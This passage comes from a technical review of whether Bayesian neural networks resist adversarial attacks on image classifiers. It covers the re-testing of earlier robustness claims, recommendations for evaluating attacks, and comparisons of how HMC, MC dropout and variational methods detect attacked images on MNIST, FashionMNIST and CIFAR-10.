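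For the other inference methods, the genetic algorithm was still more effective on MNIST, but PGD was slightly more effective on FashionMNIST. PGD also became more effective as the approximation became cruder, and it reduced the accuracy of SWAG networks on MNIST to about 10%. Yuan and colleagues take this as support for the vanishing-gradient theorem, which two of them co-authored. Under that theorem, the gradient becomes less useful to an attacker as inference gets closer to exact.

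The experiment shows that the high accuracy under PGD overstated the networks' robustness, but not that every gradient attack would have failed. The PGD attack took only five steps and followed the average gradient, which makes for a weaker attack. Feng and colleagues later broke HMC networks using gradients alone, with 40 steps and the correct loss, although they allowed larger perturbations.

PGD already required a lot of computation at five steps, because Yuan and colleagues assumed 100 weight samples per step. They equate the attack with 1,000 steps against an ordinary network. Five steps of 100 samples come to only 500, so they presumably counted the restart as a second run. A genetic algorithm needs no backward passes, but it must evaluate every candidate perturbation in every generation, again with many weight samples.

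### Recommendations for testing

Feng and colleagues drew seven recommendations from the faults they had found:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model. For a random network with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, this means raising the loss of the averaged prediction.
2. Check that softmax is applied only once. If the network outputs probabilities, remove the softmax from the attack's loss.
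3. Fix the normalisation layers at test time, but leave dropout and any other random parts switched on.
4. Monitor the gradients throughout an attack on accuracy. They should never vanish.
5. Increase the perturbation limit until the network fails. If it fails only at a larger limit, look for masked gradients. If it never fails, attack a fixed network with weights from the posterior, or a few fixed samples.
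6. If PGD does not work, try AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that need no manual tuning.
7. Attack whatever the system relies on. If it rejects uncertain inputs, target both the label and the uncertainty, as PGD+ does.

The fifth check is conclusive on greyscale images at a limit of 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every image the same grey. Guessing among ten balanced classes should give 10% accuracy, so accuracy well above that means the attack is flawed.

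The list does not specify how many weight samples to use. Däubener and Fischer's results suggest that the number should differ between models, because a posterior with more varied samples needs more of them to give an equally reliable gradient. To compare inference methods fairly, one could increase the number for each method until its robust accuracy stops falling. Using the same number for every method is simpler, but it may make HMC look more robust than mean-field inference because the gradient used to attack it is less reliable.

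## What did the comparisons of 2017 to 2021 report, and which survived re-testing?

Between 2017 and 2021, most published comparisons found that Bayesian neural networks either resisted attacks better than ordinary networks or became more uncertain when an attack succeeded. The most striking of these results failed in 2024, when Feng and colleagues corrected the attacks and reran them. On MNIST, HMC's accuracy under PGD fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.19%, and mean-field inference's fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. A detector based on MC dropout did no better than chance.

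These re-tests covered four papers, one on detection and three on accuracy. They left out several studies that compared one approximation with another, so readers have to judge those studies by their reported methods.

### Early reports of higher uncertainty under attack

MC dropout is a form of variational inference, and it tends to report too little uncertainty. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, tried to correct this by changing the divergence that training minimises. With p as the posterior and q as its approximation, they used the family

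D_α(p ‖ q) = [1 − ∫ p(w)^α q(w)^(1−α) dw] / [α(1 − α)]

As α approaches 0, the α-divergence becomes KL(q ‖ p), the usual variational objective. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL(p ‖ q), which penalises q for missing regions where the posterior has probability. A value of 0.5 is a compromise between the two.

In practice, they ran each training image through K random sub-networks and minimised

−(1/α) ln[(1/K) Σ p_k^α]

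plus a penalty on large weights. Here p_k is the probability that sub-network k gives to the correct label. The effect of α is easiest to see with two sub-networks:

| Probabilities of the correct label | Loss, α → 0 | Loss, α = 0.5 | Loss, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.916 | 0.693 |

The usual objective penalizes disagreement between the sub-networks, while the α = 1 objective depends only on their average probability. Training with α = 1 therefore leaves the sub-networks freer to disagree, and mutual information measures that disagreement.

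Li and Gal trained dropout networks on MNIST with α set to 0, 0.5 and 1, and compared them with an ordinary network. All the networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units. Under FGSM, the dropout networks kept more of their accuracy, especially the one with α = 1. At a perturbation of 0.2, the ordinary network confidently mislabelled a 7 that people could still read. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but with high entropy.

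A second attack used 40 steps of size 0.01 to try to make the networks classify other digits as 0. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain at the end, and where they became confident, the image had come to resemble a real zero.

Li and Gal called these results initial and asked for much more research. They predicted with only ten weight samples and ran FGSM through Cleverhans, a software package that applies softmax to whatever the network outputs. This caused a double softmax in Smith and Gal's later code and may have done so here too. Feng and colleagues tested ordinary MC dropout, which corresponds to α → 0, and found that its uncertainty failed under PGD. They did not test the versions with α = 0.5 or 1, which Li and Gal designed to be more uncertain.

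In the same year, Rawat and colleagues compared four approximations on MNIST. The first two were MC dropout and Bayes by Backprop. The third, probabilistic backpropagation, gives each weight an independent Gaussian, like Bayes by Backprop, but updates the Gaussians one training example at a time instead of maximising the ELBO. The fourth, the variational matrix Gaussian, treats each layer's weights as a single matrix and keeps some of the correlations between them.

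FGSM quickly reduced the accuracy of all four methods, while total uncertainty, mutual information and the variation ratio rose. The same happened when the attacked images were generated using a separate, ordinary network. The methods differed, however. Probabilistic backpropagation became much more uncertain even at perturbations too small to see, yet it was very confident about two kinds of meaningless noise with the same pixel statistics as MNIST.

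Such differences are hard to attribute to inference because the networks also differed. MC dropout used a convolutional network, Bayes by Backprop used two layers of 1,200 units, and the other two methods used two layers of 400.

Rawat and colleagues also found that confidence and mutual information followed similar patterns for images attacked with a perturbation limit of 0.5 and images with random noise of standard deviation 0.5. They took this as a sign that the networks recognise attacked images as far from the training data. But at a limit of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image grey, so the similarity is weak evidence about perturbations that people would miss. The similarity also suggests that a detector would have trouble telling an attack from harmless noise.

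The attack in this study followed the correct gradient, with 100 weight samples, but was weak because it took only one step. In Feng and colleagues' FGSM results on MNIST, which agree with this study, mean-field inference had an ASA of 75.0% and MC dropout 83.3%, compared with about 51% and 55% for random rejection. Under 40 steps of PGD, both networks scored well below chance. Uncertainty therefore does rise under FGSM, but this does not show that Bayesian networks can detect attacks in general.

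### Two detectors based on dropout

Feinman and colleagues proposed one of the first detectors of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), using uncertainty estimates from dropout networks. Carlini and Wagner defeated it the same year in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. According to Feng and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner also defeated most of the other detectors of the time.

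In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) identified a limitation of this early work: researchers computed the perturbation on an ordinary network and considered uncertainty only at prediction time. This tests a detector against an attacker who ignores it, which is a much easier case than an attacker who plans for it.

Smith and Gal used a harder dataset in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018). Their ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, labelled photographs as cats or dogs. They attacked it with ten gradient steps and a perturbation limit of 10/255, then measured how well uncertainty separated the attacked photographs from clean and noisy ones. They reported that epistemic uncertainty in particular, measured by mutual information, could help detect the attacks.

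The published code applies dropout only once, just before the final layer. All weight samples therefore use the same image features and differ only in how they combine them. If an attack makes a cat's features look like a dog's, it does so for all the samples, so their predictions can differ only a little.

The clipping error in the code, which gave the noisy control images very low uncertainty, also raised the detector's score. A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose attacked and clean images have exactly the same distribution of uncertainty, noisy images always score lower, and the controls are half clean and half noisy. The AUROC is then

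½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75

although the detector cannot tell an attacked image from a clean one at all.

Feng and colleagues fixed the faults and repeated the experiment with the original ten-step attack, a 40-step PGD attack and a two-stage attack on the label and the uncertainty. They plotted accuracy on the kept images against the share rejected. This curve rises if the detector works, but it was flat or falling even when the attack targeted only the label. A falling curve means the network rejected more clean images than attacked ones. Epistemic uncertainty worked no better than total uncertainty.

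They did not recompute the AUROC, so there is no corrected figure to compare with the original. They also did not re-test ensembles of dropout networks, so their results don't show how much a stronger attack would reduce the AUROC of 0.77 that Gal and Smith reported for an ensemble of five, also on cats and dogs.

### Sampling compared with variational inference and dropout

Cardelli and colleagues compared HMC, mean-field inference and MC dropout by estimating the probability that a network drawn at random from the approximate posterior is robust, rather than by measuring robust accuracy. They drew one set of weights from the posterior, which gives an ordinary network, and checked whether any perturbation within the limit changed its output. They repeated this many times to estimate the probability.

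The number of repetitions follows from a standard bound. To keep the error of the estimate within θ, except with probability γ, it is enough to draw

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

networks. With θ = γ = 0.075, that comes to 292. A tighter bound needs at most 181 if the probability turns out to be above 0.9, and at most 171 if it is below 0.1. This matters because every draw requires a separate check of a whole network.

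Cardelli and colleagues used a verification method that bounds a network's output over every permitted perturbation, and tested it on small image regions and two digits, 1 and 7. As the perturbation grew, the estimated robustness fell gradually with HMC and mean-field inference, and more gradually with HMC, but it dropped suddenly from 1 to 0 with MC dropout. The dropout sub-networks behaved almost like one network, so nearly all of them were robust or nearly all of them were not.

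The same pattern appeared with FGSM and PGD attacks on 50 images from the full MNIST test set. MC dropout did better against weak attacks and HMC against strong ones. This crossover would be expected if dropout samples fail together while HMC samples fail at different attack strengths. It need not mean that HMC's predictions are harder to attack on average.

HMC was the most robust method in every test on a two-class set of German traffic signs, but it was sometimes less accurate than the other methods. The tests used a convolutional network with about 4.3 million weights.

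Because Cardelli and colleagues attacked each sampled network separately, they had no gradients to average and could not have averaged them wrongly. The paper does not describe the attack's loss in enough detail to rule out a double softmax. A larger problem is how to interpret the measure:

- It can be near zero for a model whose averaged prediction is safe. In the earlier example with 100 black pixels, each sampled network fails under a perturbation tailored to it, yet the average over the posterior keeps the right label.
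- It can be fairly high for a model whose averaged prediction fails. If 60% of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.51 under attack and the rest give it zero, the average is only 0.31.
- For the attacks on the full digit set and the traffic signs, the measure used a label drawn at random according to the class probabilities. An unsure network therefore counts as less safe, even if its most probable label never changes.

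The HMC networks may also have been far from the exact posterior. Each sample came from five leapfrog steps of size 0.01, for a path length of 0.05. The rule that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues later recommended would give a length of about 1.57 for the prior used in the fully connected layers. The MNIST network reached only about 87% accuracy, which is low for that dataset. Short paths would make HMC's samples more alike, so the contrast between its varied samples and dropout's near-identical ones is still informative.

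Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, asked whether an ensemble of networks sampled with SGLD resists attack better than a single network. They also tested Bayesian Dark Knowledge, which trains one "student" network to imitate the ensemble's predictions. Using training images with a little random noise added, the student learns to minimise the KL divergence between the ensemble's class probabilities and its own. It needs far less storage than the ensemble, which could contain almost 10,000 networks.

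The experiments used small convolutional networks and 40 steps of PGD, with perturbation limits from 0.05 to 0.3 on MNIST and from 0.005 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. They excluded every image that any of the models misclassified before the attack, so differences in ordinary accuracy did not affect the comparison. The SGLD ensembles were much more robust than an ordinary network on both datasets, and larger ensembles did better than smaller ones. The student network was only slightly more robust than an ordinary network. Adding more noise to its training images improved its robustness a little but lowered its accuracy on clean images.

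Vadera and colleagues concluded that the student fails to reproduce the ensemble's predictions away from the training data. Another possible explanation is an error in their attack. They state that the gradient of the ensemble's loss is the plain average of the separate networks' gradients, which is wrong for cross-entropy. Feng and colleagues found the same mistake in Carbone and colleagues' code. A poster by Vadera and colleagues confirms that they accumulated gradients this way, one model at a time.

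This mistake has no effect on a single network, for which the plain average and the correct gradient are identical. The ordinary network and the student therefore faced a correct attack, while the ensemble faced one that did not target its actual prediction. This bias would produce the reported pattern, in which a large ensemble looks robust and its student does not. Part of the ensemble's advantage may still be real, since Rawat and colleagues found that the two gradients had similar effects on uncertainty in a one-step attack. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with the correct gradient to find out how much.

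The study also measured only whether labels changed, so even if the ensemble's advantage survived re-testing, it would not show that SGLD gives higher uncertainty on the images that fool it.

### Claims of near-immunity, and the re-tests

Carbone and colleagues ran experiments meant to support their theorem on vanishing gradients. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they trained HMC networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units (about 1.8 million weights) and variational networks with three layers of 512 units. Both methods reached about 95% accuracy on MNIST. On FashionMNIST, accuracy was 89% for HMC and 92% for the variational networks.

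They first measured the gradient of the loss at the test images. The gradients of single sampled networks were far from zero, but the average shrank towards zero as they added samples. This agrees with the theorem, though it is weak evidence of robustness. If gradients vary in sign, their average shrinks at first simply because more of them cancel. Since FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, a tiny gradient can be as useful to an attacker as a large one.

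Carbone and colleagues then reported that FGSM and PGD were almost harmless to both kinds of network. In an experiment on thousands of architectures, the more accurate Bayesian networks were also more robust, whereas ordinary networks showed the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They suggested that high accuracy might indicate robustness in Bayesian networks.

Feng and colleagues re-tested the MNIST results with a limit of 0.3 and the corrected attack code. The table gives robust accuracy.

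| Method | Attack | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Mean-field | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Mean-field | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The re-tested networks had accuracies on clean images of 95.89% for HMC and 97.35% for mean-field inference, so poor training did not cause the collapse. The reported figures already looked odd because both methods had slightly higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, even though PGD searches more thoroughly and should lower accuracy more.

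The re-test also shows that a one-step attack can be misleading when comparing approximations. Under FGSM, mean-field inference seems more than four times as robust as HMC. Under PGD, HMC is slightly ahead, but both are far below the 10% accuracy expected from guessing.

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the theorem. Their result is stronger evidence about the published numbers than about exact inference. Their appendix describes an HMC network for MNIST with about 96% accuracy, close to that of the re-tested network. It was trained on 10,000 images, and each sample came from 20 steps of size 0.001, a path of length 0.02. They discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100. If each weight followed a random walk, it would move only about 0.2 over the kept samples. If the re-tested network used these settings, its samples probably covered only a small part of the posterior.

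Blaas's 2021 thesis, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, compared HMC with ordinary training on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness. Feng and colleagues describe this result as the first negative evidence about Bayesian neural networks.

Feng and colleagues published no corrected figures for Carbone and colleagues' FashionMNIST networks or for the experiment on thousands of architectures. If those experiments used the same attack code, the reported link between accuracy and robustness has no reliable support either. The faults also appear in the code of *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), by Wicker and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2020 paper. Feng and colleagues estimate that HMC's true robust accuracy there, on FashionMNIST at a limit of 0.1, was about 6% rather than the apparent 40%.

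The last re-tested paper was *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization* (2021), in which Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty to make a Bayesian network more robust. Feng and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST with the published code. They attacked it first with the original settings and then with the correct gradient, a single softmax and a normal step size. PGD took 15 steps.

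| Limit | Attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | FGSM | 44.23% | 24.04% |
| 0.16 | PGD | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| 0.3 | FGSM | 25.30% | 8.63% |
| 0.3 | PGD | 3.64% | 0.04% |

Zhang and colleagues claimed the largest benefit at the smaller limit. The fall to 0.04% is a small change from the result of the original attack, which had already reduced accuracy to 3.64% at the same limit. The choice of limit and attack therefore mattered at least as much as the faults. Feng and colleagues say that the penalty gave no significant gain, but they published no figures for a network without it. Their figures show that the network was not robust, but not whether the penalty helped slightly.

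### Results outside the re-tests

Feng and colleagues set out to re-examine every paper that claimed robustness for Bayesian neural networks, had public code and had not already been refuted. Two studies from 2021 had no public code, so they were excluded. Uchendu and colleagues applied variational inference to two large convolutional architectures, VGG and DenseNet, and reported a marginal improvement over ordinary training. Pang and colleagues tested VGG networks with Bayes by Backprop and a related method, Flipout, and reported surprisingly high robustness.

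Without code, Feng and colleagues could not check either result for the usual faults, but they did attack Bayes by Backprop in their own experiments. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had a robust accuracy of 5.25% under PGD, compared with 4.74% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The difference is well within the variation between runs. These figures are compatible with a marginal improvement like the one Uchendu and colleagues reported, but they make it hard to believe that Bayes by Backprop substantially protects a large convolutional network.

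## Which inference method keeps the most useful uncertainty under strong attack?

HMC kept the most useful uncertainty in the one direct comparison under strong attacks, but it was tested there only on small networks and greyscale images. Feng and colleagues compared it with MC dropout, mean-field inference and FSVI. Under PGD on MNIST, HMC had an ASA of 63.2%, while the other three methods scored between 24.6% and 38.8%. Random rejection would give about 50%. HMC would have needed too much computation on CIFAR-10, where the other three all scored about 20%. More accurate inference may explain HMC's lead, but the HMC networks may also have had less training data and fewer weights than the others.

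### The set-up

The comparison used a small convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network with 18 layers. All four methods ran on the CNN for MNIST and FashionMNIST. All except HMC also ran on ResNet-18 for these two datasets and CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks of both types provided a baseline for accuracy.

The attacks were FGSM, PGD and PGD+, which also lowers the model's uncertainty. Each attack step used ten weight samples, while the defender used 100 samples to predict. The detection test sets were half clean and half attacked.

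### Accuracy collapses for every method

The first table gives the percentage of images that each CNN classified correctly.

| CNN | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 32.8 | 6.7 |
| MC dropout | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 18.5 | 5.4 |
| Mean-field | 99.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
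| FSVI | 99.3 | 41.9 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

Under PGD, every CNN did worse than the 10% expected from guessing. The ordinary CNN had the highest accuracy on both datasets, though the differences are too small to matter. The results for ResNet-18 were similar:

| ResNet-18 | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
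|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 10.2 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Mean-field | 2.1 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 4.3 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| FSVI | 6.5 | 0.4 | 28.2 | 4.6 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary | 3.6 | 0.4 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

The MNIST figures for MC dropout on ResNet-18 probably contain a copying error. The FGSM result, 10.19% with a margin of 1.51, is identical to the CNN's, and the PGD result, 5.20%, is the CNN's 0.52% with the decimal point moved.

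Accuracy under FGSM can be a misleading measure of robustness. On CIFAR-10, FSVI looks almost twice as robust as an ordinary network under FGSM, but their accuracies under PGD differ by less than half a percentage point. The results under FGSM also depend heavily on the architecture. Mean-field inference had 2.6% accuracy on MNIST with this CNN, but 51.5% in the previous section's re-test, which used a different network.

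Feng and colleagues also varied the perturbation limit and the training settings, including the prior variance, learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the training data). They found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller limits either. Changing the inference method therefore did little to keep the predicted labels correct under attack, so any benefit has to come from the uncertainty estimates.

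### Detecting the attacked images

The next table gives the ASA in percent. The MNIST and FashionMNIST results are for the CNN, and the CIFAR-10 results are for ResNet-18.

| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | – | – | – |
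| MC dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| Mean-field | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| FSVI | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Under plain PGD, random rejection would score about 50% on all three datasets, and the worst possible detector would score about 15%. MC dropout, mean-field inference and FSVI scored well below random rejection, so a user who rejected the most uncertain images would mostly throw away clean ones and keep attacked ones.

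This happened even though plain PGD doesn't target uncertainty, because an attack that continues past the class boundary can increase the network's confidence in the wrong answer. The same effect occurs in much larger models with only one set of weights. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) measured entropy in CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions, and found lower entropy on attacked images than on clean ones in most of 16 datasets.

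Random noise did not cause this problem. When Feng and colleagues replaced the attacked images with ones containing Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation equal to the attacker's limit, every method had an ASA of at least 97.9%. For nearly all of the noisy images, the networks either classified the image correctly or gave the error high uncertainty. Good results under noise are therefore not evidence that a method's uncertainty will remain useful under attack.

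Feng and colleagues conclude that all methods fail at detection and come quite close to the minimum ASA. That conclusion is too strong for HMC on MNIST. A detector would get HMC's score of 63.2% under PGD if it rejected 46% of the attacked images before any clean ones and could not tell the rest from clean images. About 65% of the images left after those rejections would have the right label. HMC's uncertainty is informative, but a system that is wrong on about a third of the images it accepts is still unsafe for most purposes.

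HMC's 60.2% under PGD+ is harder to interpret because the published tables don't give accuracy under that attack. The attack's second stage can push some images back to their correct label. If that happened to 20% of the attacked images, random rejection would also score about 60%. The result under plain PGD is better evidence because HMC classified only 0.6% of those images correctly.

On FashionMNIST, HMC scored slightly below random rejection under PGD and further below it under PGD+. It still beat the other methods by 12 to 17 percentage points, but the lead had no practical value because rejecting images at random would have worked better.

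Feng and colleagues report ASA at only one perturbation limit for each dataset. Uncertainty might be more useful against smaller perturbations, which they suggest studying in future work. They also give no ASA for the ordinary networks. These networks have no weight samples to compare, but they can still be used to reject images based on the entropy of their predictions. Without that baseline, readers can't tell from the table whether MC dropout or variational inference improved detection.

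### The ranking changes with the attack

FSVI had the highest ASA on MNIST under FGSM and the lowest under PGD+. MC dropout ranked third under FGSM, last under PGD and second under PGD+. A researcher who tested only one attack could therefore recommend the wrong approximation.

Part of FSVI's lead under FGSM comes from its 41.9% accuracy on the attacked images, which raises ASA however good its uncertainty is. To separate the two effects, one can calculate the ASA that each network would get from random rejection and from perfect rejection of its errors, then see where the measured score falls between them. If a is the share of the whole test set that the network labels correctly, random rejection gives an ASA of a and perfect rejection gives a − a ln a. For HMC under FGSM, a is 60.4%, the average of 99.3% and 21.4%, and perfect rejection gives 90.8%.

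| Method (MNIST, FGSM) | Random rejection | Measured ASA | Perfect rejection | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.4% | 86.7% | 90.8% | 86% |
| MC dropout | 54.8% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 87% |
| Mean-field | 50.9% | 75.0% | 85.3% | 70% |
| FSVI | 70.6% | 88.5% | 95.2% | 73% |

By this measure, MC dropout and HMC ordered the images best under FGSM, and FSVI did only slightly better than mean-field inference. Under PGD on MNIST, accuracy was close to zero for all four methods, so their ASAs are directly comparable.

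On MNIST, the second stage of PGD+ greatly reduced the ASA of FSVI and mean-field inference but lowered HMC's by only 3 percentage points. FSVI's uncertainty held up better than mean-field inference's under the two attacks that target only the label, perhaps because FSVI's training objective can reward high uncertainty on images unlike the training data. An attacker who follows the gradient of that uncertainty can apparently still find nearby images where it is low.

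### How confident the errors are

Feng and colleagues also report the average NLL of the kept images, where lower values are better. The results for the CNN on MNIST are:

| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.20 | 1.51 | 4.06 | 4.45 |
| MC dropout | 0.00 | 1.70 | 10.42 | 10.03 |
| Mean-field | 0.00 | 2.48 | 8.75 | 10.84 |
| FSVI | 0.02 | 0.42 | 7.48 | 10.34 |

HMC's NLL under PGD+ is less than half that of the other methods. One might conclude that HMC makes much less confident mistakes, but most of the difference comes from which images it keeps. The correct predictions contribute almost nothing to the average, so it is roughly the share of errors among the kept images, 1 − ASA, multiplied by the typical NLL of one of those errors. Dividing the NLL by 1 − ASA therefore estimates how confident the accepted errors were. Under PGD+, this gives:

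- HMC: 4.45/0.398 = 11.2
- MC dropout: 10.03/0.727 = 13.8
- Mean-field inference: 10.84/0.797 = 13.6
- FSVI: 10.34/0.825 = 12.5

An NLL of 11.2 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 70,000 for the correct label. HMC averages its predictions over 100 samples, so on a typical accepted error, no single sample can have given the correct label a probability above about 0.14%. HMC accepted fewer errors than the other methods, but on those it did accept, its samples consistently gave the correct label almost no probability.

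The value of 13.8 for MC dropout looks like a software limit. A loss function printed in the paper's appendix adds 0.000001 to each probability before taking the logarithm, to prevent errors when the probability is zero, so the NLL of one image cannot exceed −ln 0.000001 = 13.8. If the same function produced these results, even the worst possible detector would average only about 0.847 × 13.8 = 11.7, and the highest figure that Feng and colleagues report for any network is 11.58. Mean-field inference and MC dropout might therefore differ in how confident their errors are without a corresponding difference in NLL.

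FSVI's errors under FGSM were much milder. The same division gives 0.42/0.115 = 3.7, or a probability of about 2.6% for the correct label. Under plain PGD, the quotient rises to 12.2, so FSVI limited overconfidence only under the weaker attack.

Oddly, HMC had a better (lower) NLL on a mixture of clean and noisy images (0.10 ± 0.04) than on clean images alone (0.20). The paper doesn't explain this, so the HMC results call for some care. It also gives no NLL for HMC on FashionMNIST.

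### Does FSVI lead on larger networks?

Feng and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that FSVI is more robust than mean-field inference and MC dropout when strong attacks target a ResNet-18 that rejects uncertain images. On CIFAR-10 under PGD+, the ASA was 20.09% for FSVI, 19.89% for mean-field inference and 19.73% for MC dropout. The error margin for mean-field inference alone was 1.51 percentage points, more than four times the largest gap between the methods. Under plain PGD, MC dropout beat FSVI by two percentage points.

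The NLL under PGD+ gives no consistent winner either:

| ResNet-18, PGD+ | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 11.56 | 11.06 | 11.08 |
| Mean-field | 11.58 | 10.01 | 10.44 |
| FSVI | 10.29 | 10.86 | 10.62 |

FSVI had the lowest NLL on MNIST, and mean-field inference had the lowest on the other two datasets. Mean-field inference's leads over FSVI may be due to chance, since its error margins range from 0.65 to 1.08. For networks of this size, these results give no good reason to prefer one of the three approximations for protection against attack. FSVI has a clear lead on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, but an attacker who can run FGSM can also run PGD.

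### Why HMC may have come out ahead

On MNIST, HMC leads the other methods by more than 20 percentage points under PGD and more than 30 under PGD+. The margins of error are below 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. It could reflect better inference or some other difference between the networks.

Better inference may preserve more useful uncertainty because variational methods tend to understate the spread of the posterior, which makes confident errors more likely. Gillis and Trappenberg describe MC dropout's sub-networks as correlated, which would also limit their disagreement. The dropout rate here was only 0.1, which gives the weights a fairly small spread. HMC came first on both datasets under PGD and PGD+, as one would expect if accurate inference helps.

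However, the short HMC chain in the paper's appendix probably covered only a small part of the posterior and is unlikely to have visited several modes. The supposed advantage of multi-mode methods therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

The most obvious alternative explanation for HMC's greater uncertainty is a smaller training set. According to the appendix, HMC used 10,000 MNIST images to save memory, while the full training set has 60,000. The appendix mentions no such limit for the other methods. Less data generally means a wider posterior, even under exact inference. For example, in a linear model with one weight, a prior variance of 1, unit noise variance and n training inputs equal to 1, the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1), which is about six times as large with 10,000 inputs as with 60,000.

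The paper is inconsistent about whether this applies to the networks in the main comparison. The appendix gives the HMC network's accuracy as about 96%, but the main results give 99.26%, which means less than a fifth as many errors. The appendix also says HMC ran only on MNIST, although the main results include FashionMNIST. The appendix may be describing the HMC network from the re-tests, which had a similar accuracy, but it says the network was a CNN. Unless the main comparison used other settings that the paper doesn't report, one of the accuracy figures must be wrong.

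The size of the network is another problem. According to the main text, the HMC network had only 100,000 parameters. The appendix describes a CNN with two convolutional layers, which have 32 and 64 filters of size 3 × 3 and are each followed by 2 × 2 pooling, then 256 hidden units and the outputs. For 28 × 28 images and ten classes, this CNN would have about 431,000 parameters without padding in the convolutions, or 824,000 with it. HMC may therefore have run on a smaller network than the other methods. Cobb, Baydin and colleagues, who introduced hamiltorch, the HMC software used here, report that it scales to CNNs with over 400,000 parameters, so a smaller network would not have been necessary.

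Training length also differed. HMC took about 4,000 gradient steps in total with the settings in the appendix. The mean-field CNN trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, or about 94,000 steps if it used all 60,000 images. Long training can make a network more confident, because the loss keeps falling slightly as the outputs become more extreme. But the mean-field ResNet-18 trained on MNIST for only ten epochs, or about 4,700 steps, and its NLL under PGD+ was 11.58, close to the apparent maximum. So short training alone doesn't seem to produce cautious predictions, although the architecture was different.

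The attack might have been weaker against HMC. If HMC's samples vary more, a gradient computed from ten of them is less reliable, which could explain why the second stage of PGD+ achieved so little. But the attack could also have been stronger against HMC, because HMC had only 100 stored samples and the defender used 100 samples for each prediction. If the attacker drew from the same 100, its 80 steps of ten samples each would have used nearly all the samples behind the defender's prediction. An attacker could not do this against the variational methods, which can draw fresh samples every time.

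### Experiments that would settle it

The most useful control would be to train mean-field inference, FSVI and MC dropout on the same 10,000 images as HMC, with the same CNN. If mean-field inference still had an ASA of about 20% under PGD+, neither the amount of data nor the size of the network could explain HMC's lead. If it rose to around 60%, the original comparison would provide little evidence about the effect of inference. The networks would also need similar accuracy on clean images, since a poorly trained network may have high uncertainty on every input.

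A second control would measure the uncertainty of a single HMC sample. One sample is an ordinary network with fixed weights, so its entropy includes no disagreement between weight settings. If this entropy detected attacks nearly as well as the average over 100 samples, the benefit would come from how the network was trained rather than from averaging over the posterior. An ordinary CNN trained on the same images would provide the baseline that the published comparison lacks.

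One would also need to check whether the attack was equally strong against each method. Ten samples per step were enough to destroy HMC's accuracy on MNIST, but lowering its uncertainty may require more. Repeating PGD+ with 20, 50 and 100 samples would show whether HMC's ASA keeps falling. Attributing the result to the true posterior would then require several longer chains and a convergence check such as R̂.

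None of this would show how HMC performs on a large network. Feng and colleagues leave that question open because of the computation it would take. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on ResNet-20, which shows that sampling at that scale is possible, but they did not test it on adversarial images.

### Laplace, SWAG, stochastic-gradient samplers and ensembles

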